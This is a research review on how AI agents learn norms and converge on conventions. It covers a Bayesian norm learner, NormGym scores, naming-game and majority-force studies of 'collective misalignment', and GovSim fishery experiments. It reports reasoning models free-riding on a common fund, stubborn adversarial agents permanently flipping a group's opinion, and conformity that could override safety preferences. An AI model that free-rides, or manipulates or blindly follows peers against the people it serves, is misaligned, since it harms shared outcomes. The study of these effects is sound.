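A more serious problem was that the learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. When the experienced agents followed five rules, the learner had found 83 per cent of them by the end, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real, which works out at roughly nine false rules a run. That share had been 47 per cent a quarter of the way through, so more observation made the problem worse. When the experienced agents followed a single rule, only 6 per cent of the rules the learner had accepted by the end were real.

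Bad luck can't account for so many errors. A candidate rule's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95 only when the evidence favours the rule by a factor of 361. If the learner's assumptions about how agents behave without a given rule were correct, a false candidate would get that far at most once in 361 tries, or less than one false rule every five runs. So those assumptions must have been wrong. Oldenburg and Tan found two main causes. First, agents sometimes avoided a situation for reasons other than the rule. For instance, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55 per cent dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that. Second, candidate rules overlapped. A rule about a river that is 40 per cent dirty covers many of the same occasions as one about a river that is 30 per cent dirty, and a learner that considers each rule alone counts the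 same good behaviour as evidence for both.

The five rules made the group better off. When agents followed them, total reward kept rising and few orchards stopped producing apples. Most of the benefit came from the duty to clean the river. The bans on picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because saving apples for later also meant eating fewer at the time.

### How rules outlive the agents that brought them

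A newcomer that has learned a rule starts to follow it, and its behavior becomes evidence of the rule for the next newcomer. Oldenburg and Tan tested whether this is enough to sustain rules in a group of six agents, two in each role. Three of the six knew the rules at the start. Each agent had a fixed lifespan, and when it died, it was replaced by a new agent with the same role and almost no belief in any rule.

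These agents began following rules before they were nearly certain of them. Every 10 steps, each agent drew a new set of rules to follow, including each rule with a probability equal to the agent's belief in that rule. An agent that gives a rule a probability of 0.3 therefore follows it about 30 per cent of the time.

The ban on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from all five of the others. Even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve obligations, partly because a new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner. Agents also redrew the set of rules they followed, so an agent on its way to the river might draw a set without the cleaning rule and turn back. The other cleaner then saw one fewer example of the duty, which weakened its own belief in the rule. Eventually the whole group forgot obligations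 that half its members had started with.

### Rules that begin as accidents

The same process can create rules in a group that has none, without anyone intending them or punishing violations. In the last experiment, three learners started together, one in each role, with no experienced agents to copy. Each learner gave every one of the 68 candidate rules a probability of 0.05, so at first it was trying out three or four arbitrary rules at any moment. Suppose one learner stands still whenever it faces east. The others see this and count it as compliance. If their belief in the rule doubles to 0.10, as in the illustration above, they will try it twice as often, which gives everyone more evidence for it.

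Over 300 steps, average belief in the successful rules rose gradually as one agent and then another adopted them, and then all three came to agree quite suddenly. The three most common rules apparently each emerged in 8 of the 13 runs. (Oldenburg and Tan print "0.61%", presumably meaning the proportion 0.61, which is about 8 out of 13.) One of these rules was useful because it required egalitarians to clean the river once it was 30 per cent dirty. The other two forbade all movement when the river was very dirty. The ban on moving while facing east seems to have appeared in 6 runs.

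Oldenburg and Tan attribute these pointless rules partly to the built-in penalty for disobedience, which gives an agent a reason to obey any rule it believes exists, even one that doesn't help the group. They expect agents that think strategically about which rules to follow to develop better ones, but they didn't test such agents.

### Language models as newcomers

Oldenburg and Tan's learner chose from a list of 68 rules, but a language-model agent without such a list must put the rule into words itself. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such agents do this. The agent is a newcomer to a simulated café with 5 to 9 scripted customers, and it has errands to complete, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café has one hidden rule. The simulation allows moves that break the rule but immediately marks the offender with a red cross that everyone can see,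 so the agent can learn from punishments as well as from conduct.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 deliberately arbitrary rules, so that models couldn't rely on customs they had met in training. The rules fall into four families:

- 12 access rules about where agents may go, such as "everyone must leave by the left door"
- 11 procedure rules about how or when to move, such as "move only on even-numbered turns"
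- 16 coordination rules about the shape of the queue at the counter
- 11 allocation rules about sharing space, such as "at most two agents in this zone"

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and after each one it writes down what it thinks the rule is. Li and colleagues then hold its final answer fixed and test the newcomer in the café and in a new building, such as a bank or a library. They arranged each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. To succeed, the newcomer must complete both errands without a violation.

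| Newcomer (success, %) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
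| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learner (better of two) | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

The last row shows that the main difficulty is finding the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds about twice as often when it doesn't have to find it. The reinforcement learner trained for a million steps on each rule and still did worse than the three leading language models. The human score of 88 per cent uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but doesn't measure how well an average person does.

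The stronger models improved their stated rule quickly during the first 50 steps and little after that, although they kept breaking the real one. They learned most from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, decided that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without penalty, and gave it up only after being punished itself. Since the café punishes every violation, one of those unpunished moves should have been enough to rule it out. The experiment's design may have contributed, because the models' memory held only the last ten steps plus up to five older steps with a sanction, so older unpunished moves were lost.

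Models also added false rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final answers, 43 per cent had no basis in the real rule, similar to the false rules that Oldenburg and Tan's learner picked up. Li and colleagues trained a small model on related tasks, which raised its success on new rules from 0 to at most 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Other tests differ on how much models confuse habits with rules. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had already mastered, this time giving all the scripted customers an extra, unpunished habit. The model kept its perfect record on six of them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more confusion. In its tests, a newcomer had to work out a hidden rule of style, such as including a certain symbol, before other agents would share their reasoning on exam questions.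 The newcomer also copied the quirks of individual members, and kept doing so under a 200-word limit when one quirk was to write a sonnet before answering. It failed to infer that a habit only one member has is less likely to be a shared rule.

A model's own habits can also make it harder to follow a group's rule. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, placed six models in group chats with unstated rules, including opposing ones such as formal and informal address. The models complied 99 per cent of the time when the group expected informal address and 64 per cent when it expected formal address. In Bayesian terms, they had a strong prior for informality. Still, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to break a rule less often after their first mistake if they had seen more examples of the rule beforehand, so models don't always ignore what others do.

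### When the group doesn't share a rule

All of these learners look for one set of rules that binds the whole group. If no such rules exist, Oldenburg and Tan's learner can still infer some. They tested this case with experienced agents that followed no rules, but reported only the shares of real rules, which are zero no matter how many false rules the learner accepts.

None of the experiments includes two factions with different rules, but the apple illustration suggests what would happen. Suppose some agents follow the rule and leave 80 per cent of their neighbours' apples alone, while the rest have no such rule and leave 40 per cent. A learner that watches everyone equally will eventually become almost certain that the whole group has the rule if more than about 53 per cent of the agents follow it, and almost certain that there is no rule if fewer do. Both conclusions are false, and more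 observation only makes the learner surer of them, because its hypotheses don't include a rule that only some agents follow.

If the members of both factions are learning in this way, a narrow majority could convert the minority. Each agent that becomes convinced of the rule starts to follow it, which adds to the evidence for everyone else. The factions would then share a rule, but only because the minority mistook the majority's practice for a rule that already applied to them.

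Visible differences between the factions would help. Oldenburg and Tan's candidate rules already include some that apply only to cleaners, and some of NormGym's rules send agents to different doors according to shirt colour. But every such division leaves a learner with fewer agents to learn each rule from, which is partly why the cleaners' duties died out. If nothing marks the factions, the learner must first sort agents by their behaviour. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys attempts to do this, including methods that cluster agents with similar conduct, and notes that scaling them up and deciding how finely to divide a society are both hard. A learner that succeeded would know that the group has two rules, but it couldn't work out from conduct alone which one everybody should adopt.

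## Language-model agents that converge without being asked to

Language-model agents often settle on one convention by copying the agents they meet or following the majority, without working out which convention would be best. Two simple experiments have measured this tendency. In one, pairs of agents score points for making the same choice. In the other, agents see what everyone else has chosen and get no reward for matching.

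### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. In the main version, 24 agents run on the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, with both choices and the points it earned.

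The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points and doesn't mention that it belongs to a population. An agent therefore has a reason to match its current partner, but no reason to bring all 24 agents into agreement.

The agents still came to agree on a letter. At first most pairs failed to match and several letters were about equally common, but then one letter became more common until it dominated. With three of the four models, the whole group shared a letter by population round 15, where a population round is enough pairings for each agent to play at least once on average. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

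A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match, and switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. A letter that happens to be slightly more common therefore produces more matches, and more agents switch to it. The result is a convention rather than a norm because the agents don't punish each other.

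### A preference that no single agent shows

One letter won more often with every model, although the agents' first choices showed no clear preference between Q and M. If agents have no preference, each letter should win about half the time.

The preference came from how the model responded to its history. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time with an empty memory and 48.7 per cent after one encounter. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split, so a test of a single agent's first choice can't detect the preference. After two encounters, the figure rose to 56.3 per cent. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, next chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral agent would have chosen Q 84.8 per cent of the time.

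*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups, using pairs of socially loaded words. An agent that remembers up to five encounters involving two words has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, and could then simulate thousands of agents without calling the model again.

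Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

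Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of 10 in 72 per cent, groups of 100 in 98 per cent, and groups of 1,000 in nearly all. A few lucky matches at the start can determine the result in a small group, as early accidents determined the colour of some berry fields. This luck averages out as groups grow, and the result then depends on the model's uneven response to its history. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a trial with ten agents may not predict what thousands will do once deployed. For two of the eleven word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to agree at all.

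Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean only that the group's choice differs from what single agents prefer. They don't claim that either word is correct.

### How many stubborn agents it takes to change a convention

In Bach or Stravinsky, a player who always chooses Stravinsky can lead one learner to do the same. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how many such agents it takes to convert a whole group. They started with a group that had settled on one letter, with nothing else in any agent's memory, and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. If the minority was large enough, everyone else switched; otherwise, the group ended up in a mixed state.

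The letter that usually won when groups started from scratch was also harder to dislodge. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent with Llama-2-70b-Chat. The lower figure comes from groups of 48, so it amounts to one agent. Those agents also remembered only three encounters, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 per cent, but these results don't support any single figure for language models.

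The thresholds also depend on how long the researchers waited. For most models, a minority had to convert the group within 30 population rounds to count as large enough. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that copy the majority of what they have recently seen around them, while committed agents move from place to place. In many of their simulations the committed minority always won eventually, and movement sped up the change more than anything else. Their agents follow a fixed rule and aren't language models, but the result suggests that some minorities that failed within 30 rounds might have succeeded with more time.

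### Networks and memory

In the original naming game, any agent can meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents on each of eight fixed networks, where each agent could meet only three neighbours. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four were centralised or clustered, so many agents' neighbours were also connected to each other. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 encounters.

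| Network | Encounters remembered | Encounters until the group settled | Final share of pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A network counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped falling, even if several remained. With a longer memory, decentralised networks settled more slowly and centralised networks settled much faster. Centralised networks with long memories settled on several letters because each cluster kept reinforcing its own. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more letters than decentralised ones at every memory length.

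Agents can therefore match at a high rate without all sharing one convention. Most encounters succeed because they take place within a cluster, and the failures mainly involve agents that connect clusters. These bridging agents matched less often than others in all eight networks, and the difference was larger when agents had longer memories. A self-driving car that regularly crossed between two districts with different customs would have a similar problem.

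Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also asked what rule the agents seemed to be following. If b is the share of an agent's recent partners who chose a given letter, the agent can expect 100b − 50(1 − b) points from choosing that letter next. A rule based on this expectation, known as fictitious play, predicted the agents' choices better than one based on which letters had earned the agent most in the past, as though the agents were predicting what their partners would do. When the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini 240 of the same histories, each made the same choice as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time, but the researchers didn't rerun the full simulations with those models.

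### The majority force

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026 under a slightly longer title) removed the reward for matching. Agents start evenly divided between two meaningless labels, such as k and z. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the other agents' current choices and says which label it wants to support. It has no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt contains no instruction to agree with the others.

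Let m be the number of agents holding the first label minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. The probability that an agent chooses the first label is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, the only number that differs between models. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large it always joins the majority. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model tested follows this law, but the preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

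Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a ferromagnet. Each atom acts like a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with the rest, while heat disturbs the alignment. β corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so a cold magnet has a high β and its atoms line up, while the atoms in a hot one point up or down at random.

The group behaves differently depending on whether β is above or below 1. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group hold the first label, so m is 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that all the agents choose again at the same time.

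| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| β = 2 | 60% | 69% | 82% | 93% | 98% |

For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each round multiplies a small majority by about β. The majority shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force β in a larger group. When all agents hold the same label, each has a probability of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other one. In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters per round is therefore about Ne^(−2β), which falls below 1 when β is greater than ½ ln N. At β = 2, the expected number is about 0.4 in a group of 20, so the group will often be unanimous. In a group of 1,000 it is about 18, so the group will almost never be unanimous, even though nearly all its agents hold the same label.

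For most models, β also fell as the group grew, because agents shown a longer list followed the majority less closely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that could agree by finding the size N at which β fell to ½ ln N.

| Model | Largest group that could reach consensus |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 or more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest size tested |

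These are 2024 versions of the models, and the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at 1,000 agents. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a standard test of general knowledge. This suggests newer models could agree in larger groups, but the trend is based on only a few models.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 to 300 others. The comparison is loose because people in a group that size must keep track of relationships, whereas the agents only read a list of labels.

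In the naming game, large groups usually still agreed, except that the Llama groups often failed to agree on two word pairs. Flint and colleagues point out that their naming-game agents see only their own encounters, whereas agents in the majority-force experiment see the whole population. An agent in the naming game reads the same short history however large the group is.

### Conformity is not consent

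The agents have no conflicting interests in either experiment. In the naming game, players who match earn the same reward whichever letter they choose. In the majority-force experiment, neither label earns anything, and no agent is worse off if the other label wins. The experiments therefore can't show whether these agents would agree if their interests conflicted, which is the problem bargaining theory studies.

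Following the majority also differs from consenting to its choice. An agent that consents to a rule could have refused it and knows roughly what it is agreeing to. These agents have no payoffs to compare and no option of staying out, and their answers commit them to nothing. In the earlier example with two rules, agent 3 earns 1 under rule A and 3 under rule B, so it has good reason to hold out for B. If the formula still applied, an agent with a majority force of 2 that saw the others following A would join them about 98 per cent of the time, so its choice would not show whether it found A acceptable.

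### When a group gets stuck on the option its members like less

Meaningless labels also hide the effect of an agent's own preferences. In early tests with the labels "yes" and "no", models leaned so strongly towards "yes" that the simple formula no longer fitted. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore added a second number, h, for the model's preference:

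P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h favours the first option. For example, an agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when m is −0.2, which means that 60 per cent of the group hold the second option. If β is 2 and the group is evenly split, this agent chooses the first option 69 per cent of the time, and the group will move towards it. But if 90 per cent of a large group start with the second option, the majority's influence outweighs the preference, and the group settles with about 94 per cent holding the option they like less. At this value of β, a group can get stuck on the less-liked option only if h is below about 0.27. With h = 0.4, the same group would move to the first option.

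The researchers estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the pairs, Gemini on 60 per cent and ChatGPT on 30 per cent. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved towards self-identification, but groups that started with 90 per cent holding "biological sex classification" almost always stayed there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always moved to renewable energy, whatever the starting split.

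Temporary pressure can also have a permanent effect. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that had settled on gender self-identification, the group switched to the other opinion and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. Physicists call this kind of lasting effect hysteresis. The agents have no memory, so the only trace of the past is the current list of opinions, but this was enough to keep the group at its new opinion. In the energy case, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The 35 stubborn agents made up about 41% of the enlarged group, which is more than the "small numbers" of adversarial agents the paper warns about.

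The researchers conclude that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee that a group of them will be safe. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that individually aligned agents can settle into stable, collectively misaligned states "purely through conformity". The article gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient design because it is already common in the code. As in the work on word pairs, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even split. That opinion could be harmless, or even better than the one the model prefers. But the same mechanism would work against a preference for safe behaviour if that preference were weak enough compared with the majority force.

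### Agents that post but barely influence one another

Outside the laboratory, agents do not necessarily converge, even when many of them are in constant contact. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied it when it had more than two million registered agents, and found little sign that taking part changed how the agents behaved.

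Li, Li and Zhou used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared posts from different days. The average post soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained very different, and groups of similar posts didn't draw closer together. Agents hardly adjusted what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they interacted with. No agent stayed influential for long, and the agents didn't agree on who the influential ones were. The researchers call this "interaction without influence" and attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared social memory.

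The study measured what agents wrote about and how they wrote it, so it doesn't rule out a shared rule on some narrower matter, such as how to reply to a question. Differences between Moltbook and the laboratory could explain the result. Moltbook agents can write about anything and don't have to match anyone, whereas the agents in the experiments had to choose from a short list and saw in their prompts what others had chosen.

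## Asking "what if everybody did that?" in a shared fishery

The agents in the majority-force experiment agreed by reading a list of everyone else's choices. An agent might instead work out a shared rule on its own by asking what would happen if everyone did what it is about to do, a test known as universalization. If all the agents reach the same answer, they can follow the same rule without copying, punishing or voting.

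Immanuel Kant gave the test its best-known form in 1785. He held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow as a law. The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues reported in 2020 that people use similar reasoning in moral judgments about social dilemmas.

### Kant's question as an equilibrium

In 2010 the economist John Roemer turned the test into a concept for analysing games, which he called Kantian equilibrium. In the simplest case, where all agents are in the same position, each asks which action it would most like everyone to take. An agent in a Nash equilibrium asks which action is best for itself, given what the others do. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) summarises Roemer's main claim that agents who ask the Kantian question avoid both free-riding and overuse of shared resources.

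In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Kantian agent cooperates because it compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never considers defecting alone. In the Stag Hunt, two Kantian agents both choose the stag without having to announce anything.

In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) proposes that robots with different owners should ask this question when they share streets and walkways. He points out that asking it doesn't always lead to cooperation. In a stag hunt, if a hare were worth more than a share of the stag, each hunter would want everyone to hunt hares.

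Roemer also has a version for agents that contribute different amounts. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) explains that a set of contributions is an equilibrium in this version if no agent would prefer everyone to multiply their contribution by the same factor. An agent that would like to halve its own contribution must therefore ask whether it would like everyone to halve theirs.

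### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested universalization on language-model agents in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Each agent has instructions to maximise its long-term income.

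If the stock is h and the total catch is x, the stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(h − x) is at least h, so the largest sustainable catch is h/2. With a stock of 100 tons, five catches of 10 tons leave 50, which doubles back to 100.

If one agent takes 20 tons instead, only 40 remain, the stock regrows to 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 each. To get the stock back to 100, the agents must take only 6 each for a month.

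| Catch in tons | Greedy agent | Each of the other four | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Month 2, to restore the stock | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 26 | 16 | 90 |
| Total if all take 10 in both months | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The greedy agent gains 6 tons and the group loses 10, so this is a social dilemma. If everybody took 20, the lake would be empty after one month.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested never lasted the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, lasting that long in 53 per cent of its runs across the fishery and two other scenarios, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river. When the researchers removed the group chat for the four strongest models, overuse rose by 22 per cent. With the chat, these agents had agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable catch, so their success came partly from negotiation.

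### What one added sentence changed

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory. It warned that, as things stood, "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month." Here f(t) is the sustainable catch. (Piatti and colleagues define it as a total for the whole group, but their pasture and river prompts use one agent's share, which is 10 when the stock is full.)

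Leaving out two cases that already had the maximum survival time, the sentence increased average survival by 4 months and each agent's total catch by 29 units, out of a sustainable maximum of 120. Efficiency, which compares the group's catch with that maximum, rose by 24 percentage points. The averages conceal large differences:

| Average months survived, without → with the sentence | Fishery | Pasture | River |
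|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

### Reasoning, or following a number?

An agent that universalizes "take 20" must imagine all five agents taking 20, calculate that nothing would be left, and then look for the largest catch that everyone could take. The added sentence gives the agent the result of this reasoning, so the agent only has to stay below the stated number.

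In some of the results, the agents seem to be following the number. In the fishery, the agents listed as GPT-4 each caught 120 tons over the 12 months in every run, an average of exactly 10 a month. Piatti and colleagues also tested the models on separate arithmetic questions, and those that were better at calculating the sustainable catch survived longer in the simulation, which fits this explanation too. A model that can't do the calculation would benefit from being told the result, whether or not it takes into account what would happen if everybody overfished.

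But the sentence isn't an order, and some agents ignored it. Llama-3-70B preserved the lake and the river in every run but destroyed the sheep pasture in the first month, although the arithmetic is the same in all three. An agent that understood the principle, or simply obeyed the number it was given, should have preserved the pasture too, so the wording of each scenario evidently also mattered.

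Two further tests would help separate these explanations. In one, researchers would tell agents that the sustainable catch is 10 each, without mentioning what everyone does. In the other, they would tell agents to ask "what if everybody did that?" without giving a number. Piatti and colleagues compared only agents given the full sentence with agents not given it.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, came close to running the second test. They ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B, a newer model, without the added sentence or any conversation. In their method, each agent first works out whether the task already assigns the agents separate parts, and whether they need to act together, divide something up or take turns. It then derives a division for the whole team and takes the part assigned to its own label (A0 to A4).

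| Average share of the 12 months survived (%) | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 46.5 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| Predict the others, then reply | 63.3 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Derive a division for the whole team | 99.0 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

The second method resembles a Nash player's question and the third resembles a Kantian's, though Yuan and colleagues don't describe them that way. They explain that if an agent expects the others to harvest, it treats this as a reason to harvest first. But in the fishery, predicting what the others would do worked better than plain reasoning, so prediction isn't always harmful.

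These agents could find a sustainable catch when they had a method but no added threshold. But the method includes an instruction to divide anything that one agent can take from the rest, so this doesn't show that they would have thought of sharing by themselves. When the researchers removed the step about existing assignments, agents divided the entire stock instead of the sustainable harvest, and average survival fell from 85 to 58 per cent of the 12 months.

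### How newer models manage

Today's strongest models avoid the poor results of 2024. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setting. Large models preserved the lake with or without the added sentence, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups, DeepSeek-V3 agents could lead agents using the weaker GPT-4o-mini to behave similarly.

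Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a similar pool for 12 rounds. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5 and o3, preserved the pool in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in 40 per cent of runs.

A rule that preserves a resource isn't always the Kantian one, however. In Borah's game, each agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes out, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. From a full pool of $120, four agents that take $15 each earn $20 each. If nobody takes anything, they earn $30 each and the pool stays full. Kantian agents would therefore take nothing and earn $1,440 as a group over 12 rounds. GPT-5's agents found a sustainable rule but earned only about $925 in total.

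Cooperation also broke down for GPT-5 when Borah made one agent a king, which moved last and could take everything that was left. GPT-5 failed in all five of these runs, while GPT-4o still succeeded in all five. Universalization, or asking "what if everybody did that?", gives a king little guidance because the other agents can't do what the king does.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer but mostly smaller models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. His version of GovSim lets agents pass binding laws, but he also ran it without them. Each agent needed 7 fish a round to stay in the game, so five agents needed 35, well below the sustainable catch of 50. Yet only 72.5 per cent of the runs without laws lasted all 12 rounds, and 52.5 per cent did so without any agent starving. Neither Borah nor Rehm gave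 the agents the universalization sentence, so their results don't show how much it would help models of this generation.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

A model could be good at calculating what is best for everyone and still choose what is best for itself. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a game where agents contribute to a common fund instead of harvesting from one. Seven agents play 15 rounds without talking. Each receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the total by 1.6 and splits it equally among them.

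If all seven join the same fund, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. Each agent ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and keeps its 20 if nobody contributes. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything ends up with about 47. A Kantian agent compares 32 with 20 and contributes everything, while a self-interested agent that considers only the current round contributes nothing.

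Every round, the agents also choose between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and one without sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
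| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than traditional models but didn't profit from it. Agents running on o1-mini earned about 597 tokens each over the whole game, roughly what they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while agents running on GPT-4o earned 721.

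The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates these results, which cover only a few reasoning models, all from OpenAI and now old. One of them, o3-mini at medium effort, had no free riders. In Borah's game, o3 preserved the pool in every run when power was equal. The experiment does show that better reasoning doesn't by itself lead an agent to ask Kant's question, since the agent can use the same skill to find its best reply.

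### Kantian agents among free riders

If only some agents universalize, the others can take advantage of them. Piatti and colleagues gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch, then added a newcomer instructed to make money and not to care about the lake's future. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35. In some runs the newcomer reduced its catch after the others talked to it.

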